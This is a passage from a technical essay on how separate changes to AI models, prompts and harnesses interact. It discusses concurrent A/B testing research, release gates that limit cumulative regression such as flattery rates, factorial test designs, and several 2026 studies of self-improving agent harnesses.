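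The best-supported interaction in the case is between the bug and the display experiment. The bug's effect depended on whether the experiment was active, so the two interacted, although Anthropic calls the experiment "orthogonal". The experiment suppressed the bug's harm in the sessions where they interacted, but this meant that engineers were testing a combination in which the bug had little effect, while some customers were using one in which it had a large effect.

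The claim that the word limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes has weaker support, because Anthropic doesn't say what those changes were or what effect the limit had without them. The drop was 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so this evaluation doesn't suggest that the newer model reacted differently. The result also comes from one evaluation in a broader set, and the more evaluations a team runs, the more likely one is to show a drop by chance. Anthropic doesn't report how many it ran or how much the scores normally vary.

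Anthropic's new procedures address several of these failures. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continue to test the effect of individual lines. Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. More staff will use the exact version that customers have, which should reduce the risk that an internal experiment hides a bug. Changes that might reduce intelligence will have a longer trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic does not promise to test new changes both separately and together, so it may still be unable to tell whether a future regression comes from an interaction between changes.

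### Harness changes measured separately and together

Measurements of that kind exist for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose harnesses an automated procedure had rewritten over up to 20 rounds. The underlying model, GPT-5.4, kept the same weights throughout. The team isolated two groups of changes from eight of the resulting agents and added each group separately to the original harness. Each version attempted every task eight times and was scored by the share of attempts that succeeded.

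The team also estimated interactions for four agents that handle bank customers' requests. MiniSWE and Codex are the harnesses, and HyperAgents and AHE are the procedures that rewrote them.

| Agent | Original | First group only | Second group only | Final agent | Interaction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE, HyperAgents | 27.4% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) |
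| Codex, HyperAgents | 30.3% | 37.2% | 36.5% | 36.9% | −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) |
| MiniSWE, AHE | 27.4% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.9) |
| Codex, AHE | 30.3% | 29.6% | 34.8% | 36.2% | +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2) |

In the first case, one group of changes gave the model structured tools in place of a plain command line, and the other gave it instructions for serving customers. The groups raised the score by 7.0 and 4.6 points separately but only 5.2 together. Adding the instructions after the tools lowered the score from 34.4% to 32.6%. This 1.8-point drop is weak evidence of a sign reversal because the interval for the interaction is more than ten points wide. The final agent was still clearly better than the original on average.

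The final agent's instructions referred to the structured tools, so Wang and colleagues had to rewrite the instructions for the command line before testing them separately. Some of the estimated interaction may come from this difference in wording.

In the second case, both groups consisted largely of guidance. One put it at the start of the task and the other put it in a separate file. Both included instructions for the model to check that it had the right tool and to format its requests exactly. The second group may have added little because the first had already solved the same problems. A team that tested the two separately and expected 13 points of improvement would have got 6.6.

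A coding agent that HyperAgents built on Codex seems to show the reverse. The original scored 69.9%. One group of changes, which told the model to check its work thoroughly, lowered the score to 69.1%. Another, which installed software needed to run such checks, lowered it to 68.0%. The final agent scored 72.6%, 2.7 points above the original. The instructions may have become useful once the software was installed, and a team testing each group separately would probably have rejected both.

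The data do not establish this, because the two groups were only part of what had changed in the final agent. The remaining changes may have produced the gain, and the study gives no interaction estimate for this case. The differences are also small. The gain of 2.7 points is only about 1.6 standard errors, judging by how much scores varied between the eight rounds of attempts.

The controls give another reason to test prompt lines that seem harmless. To check whether any sensible advice would help, the team added a general reminder to the original harnesses, which included tips such as checking tools and verifying results. The score changed by less than 2 points for three of the four combinations of harness and task, but fell from 69.9% to 65.7% for Codex on coding tasks.

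Average scores can hide losses on particular tasks. The MiniSWE agent from HyperAgents scored 5.2 points higher than the original and solved 13 of the 97 banking tasks that the original had failed on all eight attempts. But it failed all eight attempts at 10 tasks that the original had solved at least once. Chance accounts for some of these reversals, since an agent that solves a task once in eight attempts may well fail all of the next eight. All sixteen agents in the study lost some tasks in this way.

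These agents are also a poor sample for estimating how often harness changes conflict. The rewriting procedures selected each final agent from many versions, usually for its high score, so a combination that failed badly would not have been chosen. The team then picked agents whose changes it could separate cleanly and, for its first two coding cases, took those with the largest gains. This selection favours changes that work well together, yet two of the four measured interactions were clearly negative. Harmful interactions could be more common or more severe among combinations not selected for their joint score.

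## What research on concurrent A/B tests has found

Large web companies test hundreds of changes at once on the same users, so they have much more data on how often changes conflict than the study of banking agents does. Their results are mostly reassuring for web pages but apply only partly to model updates.

### How tests overlap

If a company gave every A/B test its own users, it would soon run out of users. Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley report in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery* that Microsoft's search engine Bing could have run only about a hundred tests at a time that way. Companies therefore put each user in many tests at once. For each test, software turns the user's identifier into an effectively random number, which determines whether the user gets the old or the new version. Because the software does this separately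 for every test, the version a user gets in one test is unrelated to the version they get in another. If two tests each give half of the users the new version, about a quarter of users get each of the four combinations.

Companies use layers to separate tests of changes that shouldn't overlap, an approach associated with Google's *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010). Each layer splits users among its tests, so nobody is in two tests from the same layer. Users are assigned independently in each layer. With nine tests in three layers of three, each test can use a third of the users instead of the ninth it would get in a single layer, and every user is in three tests.

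Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) gives an example of two tests that need separate groups of users. One changes the text of an advertisement from black to red, and the other changes its background from grey to red. Users who get both changes see red text on a red background and can't read it.

### What an overlapping test measures

Suppose people click on the advertisement at these invented rates:

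| | Grey background | Red background |
|---|---|---|
| Black text | 10% | 11% |
| Red text | 11% | 0% |

If the two teams test on separate users, each finds that red raises the click rate by 1 percentage point. Both ship red, and the advertisement becomes unreadable. If the tests overlap and each splits users evenly, red text averages a 5.5% click rate and black text 10.5%, so the text team measures a loss of 5 points. The background team measures the same loss, and neither ships red. Statsig's *Embracing overlapping A/B tests and the danger of isolating experiments* makes this argument with a blue button on a blue background. Shipping neither change misses the gain that either would have brought alone, but it is much better than shipping both.

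The protection comes from simple arithmetic. In the notation of the first section, if a share $q$ of users has change B, an overlapping test of change A measures

$$m_A = (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + qI$$

which is A's effect alone plus part of the interaction. When half of the users have each change, the two measured effects add up to

$$m_A + m_B = (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00}) + I = Y_{11} - Y_{00}$$

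The sum of the two measured effects is exactly the bundle's effect, however strong the interaction. If both are positive, the bundle must beat the old version on that metric, apart from sampling error. With three or more changes, the sum can differ from the bundle's effect only if some effect requires at least three of the changes at once.

A bundle that beats the old version may still score lower than one of its changes alone. In the first section's sign-reversal example, the scores were 50 for the old version, 54 with A, 56 with B and 55 with both. Overlapping tests would measure gains of 1.5 for A and 3.5 for B, so both teams would ship, although B alone would score higher.

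The protection also depends on how many users get each change. If each test gives red to only 5% of users, the text team measures $1 + 0.05 \times (-12) = +0.4$ points. The background team gets the same result, so both teams ship red. Concurrent tests that give each change to few users are therefore almost as likely to miss an interaction as separate tests, unless the company compares the four combinations directly.

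### How much data an interaction needs

Comparing the combinations takes more data than measuring an average effect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out how much. Suppose $N$ users are split evenly among the four combinations, and the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group. The average effect of A compares two halves of the users, so its standard error is

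$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction combines the averages of four groups, each with only a quarter of the users:

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of the interaction estimate is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating an interaction as large as the average effect takes 4 times as many users. An interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

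Suppose a behaviour appears in about 3% of replies. If a change has an average effect of 1 percentage point, a test needs about 9,100 replies across the four versions to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power). At the same power, detecting an interaction of 1 point takes about 36,500 replies, and detecting one of half a point takes about 146,000.

A test with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. When the estimated interaction in such a test is significant, it is on average more than three times the true size. A team that looks through many small tests for significant interactions will miss most real ones and overestimate the size of those it finds.

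The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction, however. The first three rows below adapt Gelman's examples, and the last applies the same formula to a sign reversal:

| Effect of A without B | Effect of A with B | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | −10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | −20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | −40 | the same |
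| 50 | −10 | 20 | −60 | less than half |

The interactions most likely to change a release decision are therefore among the easier ones to detect, partly because an interaction this strong makes the average effect small. The comparison is less favourable if the team wants to know A's effect alone, which is estimated from only two of the four groups. The interaction's standard error is then 1.4 times that of A's effect alone. In a four-group test with 80% power to detect A's effect alone, an interaction just large enough to cancel that effect has about a 50% chance of reaching significance.

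### Why Microsoft advises relaxing

Microsoft looked for interactions among all the tests running on one day in each of four major products. Each product runs hundreds of tests a day on millions of users, who are assigned to each test independently, and tests are not isolated from each other. For every pair of tests and every metric, Microsoft checked whether one test's effect differed between users with the old and new versions of the other.

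This produced hundreds of thousands of p-values. If no tests interacted, about 5% of the p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, 0.1% below 0.001, and so on. The results for all four products closely matched this pattern. Microsoft then applied a correction that limits the share of false alarms among the results it flags. Three products had no detectable interactions. In the fourth, the correction flagged 0.002% of the pair-metric combinations. Microsoft checked the flagged cases by hand and found none in which both effects were statistically significant and pointed in opposite directions.

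The result is good evidence that strong interactions are rare among ordinary web tests, but weaker evidence about moderate ones, as Microsoft acknowledges. If there were 300,000 comparisons and the correction allowed 5% false alarms, the estimate of an isolated interaction would have to exceed about 5.2 standard errors to be detected. To have an even chance of detection, the true interaction would need to be nearly four times as large as an average effect that the same test could detect with 80% power.

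Moderate interactions would show up in the overall pattern of p-values if they were widespread, but not if they were uncommon. If 1% of comparisons involved a real interaction and each of those had a 10% chance of reaching significance, the share of p-values below 0.05 would rise only from 5% to 5.05%. The check for opposite directions can also miss milder sign reversals. It would not flag a change that clearly helps alone but slightly hurts in combination, because the harmful effect would not be significant.

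Microsoft replies that small interactions rarely matter for its decisions. Teams usually need to know whether a feature improves the product, and they would make the same choice whether the effect was 10% or 11%. Towards Data Science's *Does It Matter That Online Experiments Interact?* supports this with a mathematical model in which an interaction changes which version wins only if it is massive and has an unusual pattern. The formula for $m_A$ similarly implies that, with even splits, an overlapping test gets the direction of A's effect alone wrong only if the interaction is in the opposite direction to that effect and more than twice as large.

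Microsoft also refers to researchers at Meta, citing Statsig's article, in which a former Facebook data scientist describes his experience. He writes that Facebook ran more than 10,000 tests at once, that strong interactions were rare, and that teams could usually foresee them because they occurred within a single page or feature. His account fits Microsoft's results but adds little independent support, because he gives no data and Statsig sells software for running such tests.

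The low rate also depends on which pairs Microsoft counted. If 300 tests were split into 30 groups of ten, with each group changing a different part of the product, only 1,350 of the 44,850 possible pairs, or 3%, would change the same part. Interactions could be fairly common in that 3% and still be rare overall. Abbasi and colleagues quote LinkedIn researchers who expected an interaction between one test that added a module to the homepage and another that changed the number of stories in it. The rate across all pairs is weak evidence about pairs like this, which most resemble two changes to one chatbot.

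### When an average matches no version that will ship

*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026), published by LinkedIn, describes two overlapping tests on a product page that leads people towards a subscription. One test compared the existing content of an element on the page with four new versions. The other compared the existing page layout with two redesigns. When the tests were analysed separately, the best new content raised the conversion metric by 36.9% and the best redesign raised it by 26.2%.

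Hosseini then estimated the effect of each combination relative to the old content and old layout:

| Version | Change in the conversion metric |
|---|---|
| Best new content, old layout | +62.3% |
| Old content, best redesign | +48.6% |
| Best new content, best redesign | +96.0% |

The redesign's separate result of +26.2% is an average over users who saw different versions of the content during the tests. After the launch, everyone who reaches that element will see the same version. If the old content stays, the redesign's effect is +48.6%. If the best new content ships, the effect would be roughly +21%, since 1.96 divided by 1.623 is about 1.21.

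The two changes also had a negative interaction: their combined gain was about 15 points below the 110.9% predicted by adding their separate gains of 62.3% and 48.6%. LinkedIn transformed the metric before publication, so the size of this interaction can't be converted into lost subscriptions. Hosseini reports that the effects are not additive in either absolute or percentage terms.

LinkedIn launched the combination with the 96% gain. Hosseini writes that only a joint analysis could have identified it as the best, but the same content and redesign had already won in the separate tests. A team that shipped both winners would have made the same choice without knowing how much it would gain. The example supports Microsoft's claim that interactions often change the size of an effect without changing the decision. Hosseini also simulated a case in which analyzing the tests separately leads to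 choosing the worst combination. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

His method handles tests that only partly overlap. Of the users in at least one of the two tests, 58.5% were in both, 32.3% only in the layout test and 9.1% only in the content test. The method compares the relevant versions within each group, then averages the differences, weighted by group size. This works only if neither test changes who enters the other. In another pair of LinkedIn tests, both about notifications, 4% of users with the first test's old version entered the second test, compared with 21% of those with the new version. Comparing versions within a group would then mix the effect of the change with differences between the users who had each version.

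LinkedIn has used the method hundreds of times, always on tests that someone chose to examine. In an audit of about 50 documented analyses, 80 to 85% changed or informed a decision. That rate does not show how common interactions are, because people tend to choose pairs they already suspect. Some of the analyses did find causes that were hidden in the separate results. In one case, three machine-learning models were running simultaneously on nearly the same users and appeared equally responsible for an improvement in the standard reports. The joint analysis identified one of them as the main source. In another case, two tests both seemed to be hurting the product, but a platform migration was the main cause of the harm.

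### A much higher estimate from an online shop

Abbasi and colleagues report far more interactions than Microsoft did. They analysed 27 tests that managers at a large e-commerce company considered important, covering nearly 1.8 billion visits by over 50 million users. For each test, they checked the 50 new versions from other tests that users saw most often in the same visits. On average, 21.4% of these had a statistically significant interaction with the test in their effect on purchases. Chance alone would produce about 5%, which is roughly what Microsoft found before its correction.

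They then re-estimated each test's effect with a method called double machine learning. It predicts both purchases and exposure to the tested change from users' characteristics and the other changes they encountered, then measures how the unexplained parts of the two are related. The adjusted effect differed significantly from the standard one in 71% of the tests. In 68% of them, the standard effect was positive while the adjusted one was significantly negative or indistinguishable from zero.

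These results may reflect the method as much as the tests. Abbasi and colleagues recorded the changes a user encountered during a visit, whereas Microsoft compared the versions users were assigned to. Suppose one test changes the search page and another changes the checkout. Only people who reach the checkout encounter the second change, and they are the most likely to buy something. Comparing visits with and without that change therefore partly compares buyers with people who were only browsing, even though both tests assigned users at random. If the new search page sends more people to the checkout, it also changes who is in each group.

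Their own simulations provide some evidence for this. The standard and adjusted effects agreed when exposure to the different changes was uncorrelated, however strong the interactions were, and diverged only when the team made exposures correlated. Independent assignment doesn't normally create such correlations, but users' behaviour during a visit easily can. However, the simulations don't fully establish that the standard method is reliable, because they used a balanced mixture of positive and negative interactions, which tend to cancel in an average.

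The study also covered a single company and chose the changes that users encountered most often alongside each test, so 21.4% is a poor estimate of how often two randomly chosen tests interact. The figure is still a reason to doubt that Microsoft's rate holds everywhere, especially for changes that many people encounter in the same visit.

### How far this applies to model updates

The evidence from web tests depends on some users getting both changes at once. Separately trained versions of a chatbot can't combine the changes this way, because each reply comes from either the version with change A or the version with change B. Statsig gives a similar example of two new ranking algorithms, which a company can't run on the same user at once because each would decide the whole ranking.

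*Detecting interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) states that two tests can't interact if no users are exposed to both. Isolating website tests in this way prevents interactions while they run. With model versions, any interaction appears only once someone trains a model with both changes. A method like LinkedIn's can't estimate it beforehand because no users have been exposed to both changes.

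The arithmetic that protected the advertisement also no longer applies if a team assigns each user to the old model, a model with A or a model with B, because the measured effects then contain no part of the interaction. Both effects can be positive on a metric that the combined model makes worse. An A/B test of the finished bundle, like the one OpenAI ran for GPT-4o, measures the combined effect on the chosen metrics, but a team can run it only after combining the changes.

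Interactions may also be more common in model updates than on websites, judging by how the systems work, though the web studies did not test this. Most pairs of web tests change different pages or features. Changes to a model's weights can all affect the same reply, so nearly every pair resembles the few web tests that share a page. But shared weights don't guarantee a large interaction. Zhu and colleagues found that most pairs of fine-tuning changes had nearly additive effects on the next token.

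The size of the changes may matter too. *Interaction effects* (2022) quotes the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill as saying that inputs with large effects also tend to have large interactions. According to Statsig, large web companies are often looking for improvements of less than 1%. In Meta's experiment with Love reactions, changing the weight of one reward had effects many times larger. Two changes of that size could interfere with each other much more than two small adjustments to a web page could.

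Changes to a chatbot's harness are more like ordinary web tests. A company can randomly assign the system prompt, the memory feature and the display independently while every user has the same model. It can also test two models with two prompts in all four combinations without extra training. Overlapping tests like these help only if someone compares the combinations. In the Claude Code case, an experiment with the display hid the deletion bug from the engineers looking for it.

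OpenAI appears to run enough tests for such comparisons. On Statsig's *Interaction Detection* page, OpenAI's head of data engineering credits the software with helping the company scale to "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users", but doesn't say what the experiments changed or whether any of them interacted. If OpenAI assigns users to each experiment independently, it could repeat Microsoft's comparison of all pairs for prompts, memory and interface features using data it already collects. For changes to the weights, it would first have to train models that combine them.

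## Testing a bundle before release

After training a combined model, a team needs a rule for deciding whether to release it. Many rules limit the harm from each change or each release but not the total harm.

### Limits that let harm add up

A gate that lets each change increase flattery by up to 2 percentage points would pass all three changes in the tripled-odds example from the first section, even though the bundle flatters users in 21.4% of its replies. The gate can also miss a large total increase when the harms only add. If each of $n$ changes can add up to $L$ points, the total increase can reach $nL$, so 15 changes at 2 points each could add 30 points.

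Dividing one allowance among the changes is impractical. If ten changes share a 2-point limit equally, each may add only 0.2 points. Suppose a harmless change leaves flattery at 1%. A team needs about 300 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the change adds less than 2 points. Showing that it adds less than 0.2 points takes about 30,000 prompts per version, and the bundle could still fail because of an interaction. Applying the 2-point limit to the bundle itself takes fewer prompts and is safer, because the test includes the effects of interactions.

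If a gate requires "no significant rise", the easiest way to pass is to run a small test, because small tests rarely find anything significant. Requiring evidence that the rise is below 2 points gives the team a reason to run a test large enough to provide it.

Harm can also build up over successive releases. Medical researchers know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a set margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle, called bio-creep, in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, so treatments get worse over time. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents (small tubes that hold arteries open) when manufacturers test each generation only against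 the previous one.

The margins can allow a large loss. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, they are typically set to preserve at least half of the standard treatment's effect. If three successive treatments each preserved exactly half of the previous one's effect, the last would have an eighth of the original effect.

Anything that makes the two groups more alike makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants cross over to the other group's treatment, the chance of accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An A/B test of a chatbot has a similar weakness if most of the sampled conversations give the model no opportunity to flatter the user.

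### A fixed reference and a total allowance

The remedy is to compare every release with a fixed earlier version as well as with the last one. In this invented example, each release may add at most 1 point of flattery to the previous release:

| Version | Flattery rate | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0% | | |
| Release 1 | 2.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
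| Release 2 | 3.7% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Release 3 | 4.6% | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Release 4 | 5.5% | 0.9 | 3.5 |

All four releases pass. If the team also limits the total rise to 2 points above the reference, release 3 fails. After release 2, the next release can add at most 0.3 points unless the team first reduces flattery. Each behaviour needs its own limit, because a single average would let better coding offset more flattery.

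A fixed reference causes a different problem. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated updates to a diagnostic program under several approval rules. They scored the program on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update passed only if tests showed it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

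In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every two consecutive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell well below their starting values.

In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. This time, comparing every update with the first version worked worst, about as badly as approving everything. By then the program was much better than the first version, so the rule accepted updates that undid most of the improvement. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance.

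Feng and colleagues' own rules require an update to be acceptable relative to every approved version. In effect, it must come within the margin of the best score any approved version has had on each measure. The rules controlled bio-creep without greatly reducing how often good updates were approved. For a chatbot, the reference would tighten when a release reduced flattery and would never loosen.

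Their rules also account for the number of tests. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, a company that proposes 20 of them will ship one on average. One rule makes the tests strict enough to keep the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. The guarantees assume that the patients stay much the same over time, but chatbot users and their questions change. A team should therefore run the reference again on current prompts, with the current grader, instead of relying on its old score.

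### Choosing which combinations to train

A reference and an allowance tell the team whether a bundle is acceptable. To learn how the changes inside it behave together, the team needs further versions. A factorial design tests chosen combinations so that each run contributes to the estimate for every change. These are the main options for five changes, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score from one run to the next:

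| Design | Versions | What it reveals | Standard error of one change's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 32 | Every interaction, including those that need all five changes | $0.35\sigma$ |
| Half of the combinations | 16 | Separate effects and all ten two-way interactions, if larger ones are negligible | $0.50\sigma$ |
| A quarter of the combinations | 8 | Separate effects, if two-way interactions are negligible too | $0.71\sigma$ |
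| The bundle and five versions that each lack one change | 6 | What each change contributes when the other four are present | $1.41\sigma$ |
| The old version, then one more change at a time | 6 | What each change contributes on top of the earlier ones | $1.41\sigma$ |

In the first three designs, each change is present in half of the versions and absent from the other half, so every comparison uses all the runs. The measured effect of a change is then an average over versions with different sets of other changes. In the last two designs, each comparison uses only two runs.

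The 16 versions could be the bundle, the five versions with a single change and the ten versions with three changes. It is useful to test the old version too. Sixteen runs are just enough to estimate an overall average, five separate effects and ten two-way interactions, so the team also needs some repeated runs to measure how noisy the estimates are. The design can't separate each two-way interaction from the three-way interaction of the other three changes, so it assumes that three-way interactions are negligible. Whether that assumption holds can depend on the scale. In the tripled-odds example, the three-way interaction accounts for about 4 percentage points but is zero in log-odds.

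The eight-run design is riskier. In one standard version, change D is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent. Suppose D does nothing, and A and B have the scores from the first section's worst case: 50 for neither, 54 and 56 for each alone, and 48 for both. Versions with D average 49 and versions without it average 55. The team would conclude that D lowers the score by 6 points and drop it, although it is harmless, and the conflict between A and B would remain.

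Leaving out one change at a time shows whether the bundle would be better without that change, but the measured effects don't add up to the bundle's total effect. For example, if three changes each triple the odds of flattery, the bundle might raise the flattery rate from 1% to 21.4%, an increase of 20.4 points. Removing any one change lowers the rate to 8.3%, so each seems to account for 13.1 points, for a total of 39.3. The total can also be too low. If either of two changes is enough to cause the harm, removing one leaves the other, so neither appears responsible.

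Adding changes one at a time always accounts for the whole rise, but the share attributed to each change depends on the order. The same three changes add 1.9, 5.4 and 13.1 points, although their effects on the odds are identical. This works fairly well as a gate, since a limit of 2 points would stop the second change. However, five changes have 120 possible orders, and a team that tried a different order might keep a different set of changes.

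A simpler plan is to test every change alone and then test the bundle. That takes seven versions, including the old one, and shows how much the bundle's effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, but not which changes cause the difference. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that answers questions about sports and uses this plan to test revisions to its own prompts and instructions. The system tests each proposed edit against the same baseline, combines the edits that pass, and runs the combination on questions that were not used to draft them. It adopts the combination only if the gain exceeds the noise in the scoring. Otherwise it keeps the old version, even if some of the edits were good.

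A clean-up step then removes redundant instructions and is allowed to score slightly lower than the version just selected, up to a set margin. By default this margin equals the noise threshold, so a round that adopted new edits should still end with a higher score than it began with. A round that adopted none could lose a little, and several such rounds could produce bio-creep. The overall score rose by 10.8 points over 30 rounds, so on average any losses were smaller than the gains.

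Combining changes can preserve most of their benefits. In *EvolveNet* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a program that runs a language model improved separately on different kinds of work, and a language model then merged the improvements. On a set of data-science problems, the copies had together newly solved 20 test problems. The merged program solved 18 of these, plus two that every copy had missed. This is a favourable case, because the merging model could rewrite conflicting changes or restrict them to certain tasks, and could revise a merge once if it scored worse than the shared starting version.

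The same paper gives a bound that can help in choosing which pairs to test. If scores run from 0 to 1, the interaction between two changes can't exceed twice the share of inputs on which both have any effect. If a memory change and a new prompt for coding tasks are active together in 3% of conversations, their interaction is at most 6 percentage points overall, and probably much less. The bound doesn't help with two changes to the model's weights, since both may affect every reply.

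### Small models and repeated runs

A team can run these designs on smaller models or with shorter training. If each of these proxy runs takes 1% of the compute of a full-size run, testing all 32 combinations three times takes slightly less compute than one full-size run. The team can use the results to identify suspicious pairs of changes, then use its full-size runs to test the bundle and a few versions chosen to check those pairs.

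A small proxy model may not have the same interactions as the model being released. In the examples from earlier sections, the effect of memory on sycophancy differed greatly between models, and the best reward model depended on the model it trained. The size of an interaction in percentage points also depends on the starting rate. If two changes each triple the odds of flattery, their interaction is 3.5 percentage points when the starting rate is 1%, but only 0.4 points in a proxy that starts at 0.1%. Log-odds carry over better in this example, although measuring them in a proxy that hardly ever flatters takes a very large number of prompts.

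Repeated runs are necessary at any size, because training the same recipe twice gives two somewhat different models. Adding test prompts measures each model more precisely but doesn't reduce this variation. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. It studied a detector of faked medical scans that improves its own harness over 20 rounds while its weights stay fixed. The best set-up in the study reached 87.0% accuracy, but only 76.5% and 74.5% when repeated with different learning images. Its average across the three runs was 79.3%, no better than the 79.5% of a detector that had learned nothing.

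These three results have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. With that much variation, an interaction estimated from four single runs would have a standard error of about 13 points. Reducing that error to 2 points would take about 45 runs of each of the four versions. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and results from retraining a chatbot may vary much less than results from a system that writes its own tools. A team should therefore repeat some of its own runs to measure their variation before it interprets a difference of a few points as an interaction.

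One of the study's mechanisms combined suggestions from three separate reviews of the detector's errors. It raised accuracy by 4.0 points when added to one set-up and made almost no difference to another, measured against that set-up's average. The second set-up's accuracy appeared to fall by 7.5 points when compared with its earlier result of 87.0%, but that result did not repeat.

### Seven changes accepted one by one

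In the same study, a bundle failed after its parts had passed. In each round, the detector reviewed its mistakes on 40 labelled images and proposed changes, such as new notes in its memory or new image-analysis tools. To pass, each proposal had to leave at least as many answers correct as before on the round's own images and lose at most one correct answer on a separate set of 100 images.

In round 10 of one run, seven changes passed: three notes, a rewrite of the detector's standing reminders, a tool switched on, a tool modified and a new tool. None of them lost a single correct answer on the separate images. Once all seven were in place, the detector began to accept too many images as real. These are the figures at the end of the run, ten rounds later:

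| | Detector before any learning | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Real images correctly accepted | 60% | 94% |
| Fakes correctly identified | 99% | 72% |
| Overall accuracy | 79.5% | 83.0% |

The detector now missed 28 fakes in 100 instead of one, but its overall accuracy was higher than at the start, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement. None of the ten later rounds fixed the problem.

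Chen and Feng treat this as a failure of the combination. Interaction between the changes is a plausible explanation, but their separate effects could also have added up. The tests for single changes counted correct answers without separating real images from fakes, so a change that got four more real images right and four more fakes wrong would show no loss. Seven such changes could greatly shift the balance between accuracy on real images and accuracy on fakes, even without interacting. Scoring each change on both kinds of image would have shown whether the effects simply added up.

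The acceptance tests also stopped working after the reversal. Chen and Feng report that the detector then scored near zero on the separate images with or without a proposed change, so no proposal could lower the score. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 83% on a test set of similar composition. If the report is right, it shows another weakness of comparing proposals only with the current version, because every proposal passes once that version is bad enough. The proposals would still have failed a comparison with a fixed reference.

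They added two safeguards. The first ignores a test if the current version reproduces less than 70% of the answers it is known to have got right in that round. The second checks the changes as a batch. After each one passes alone, the system applies them all and measures recall on real images and on fakes, using 60 of the separate images. If either figure has fallen by more than 25 points since the start of the round, the system rejects the whole batch and restores the earlier state.

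The batch check produced no false rejections in 40 rounds, 20 in each of two set-ups, which is still consistent with a false-rejection rate of up to about 7%. More importantly, this result doesn't show that the check catches real reversals. Chen and Feng ran it in two set-ups other than the one that had failed, and they report no reversal that it stopped. The check also allows large falls. If the detector had been identifying 97% of fakes before round 10, a fall to 72% would have passed, because the limit allows a fall of exactly 25 points. And since the check compares each round only with its own start, the share of fakes identified could fall 20 points in one round and 20 more in the next without a rejection.

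Smaller batches are not always safer. In another set-up, the detector was limited to two new notes per round and finished at 63.0% accuracy. A harmful note got in during the first round, and the limit then held back corrections that might have undone the damage. A company that limits how much each release can change should exempt fixes and rollbacks.

The gate can also fail. In one batch of runs, a programming error let every proposal pass, and the set-up that later reached 87.0% ended at 69.5%. Chen and Feng attribute this 17.5-point difference to the missing tests, but the difference is about 10 points when measured against the set-up's average of 79.3%. Teams can guard against such errors by occasionally putting a version known to be bad through the gate and checking that it fails.

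### The same tests for single changes and bundles

A team that compares single changes with a bundle has to run the same tests on all of them. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) showed how much this matters in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, a study of programming agents that work in parallel. Each agent writes a patch, a set of edits to a program, without seeing the other agent's work. Two patches can merge with no overlapping text and still conflict. For instance, one agent may make a program keep copies of prices for faster lookup, while another adds a way to update prices that leaves the copies unchanged. Each patch works alone, but together they give customers old prices.

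The researchers took 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a web framework, and had agents do the two tasks in each pair separately. At first they ran each single patch only on the tests for its own task, and the merged patches on the tests for both. If patch B broke a test for task A, the failure would first appear after the merge and look like an interaction, because B had never been run on that test alone. Agents had also edited some of the test files, which made the grading inconsistent.

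After correcting both problems, they counted a test only if it passed with each patch alone and failed with the two together:

$$\Delta = |F_{\text{merged}} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|$$

Here each $F$ is the set of tests that fail for that version. Of 834 runs, only one still showed any interference.

Interference does exist. When the researchers deliberately changed parts of Django that the other agent's patch had to use, 105 of 108 runs failed when the changes were combined. As they point out, this result doesn't measure how common interference is. The low figure has its own bias, because Django's developers had already reviewed and merged the historical changes and may have removed any conflicts between them.

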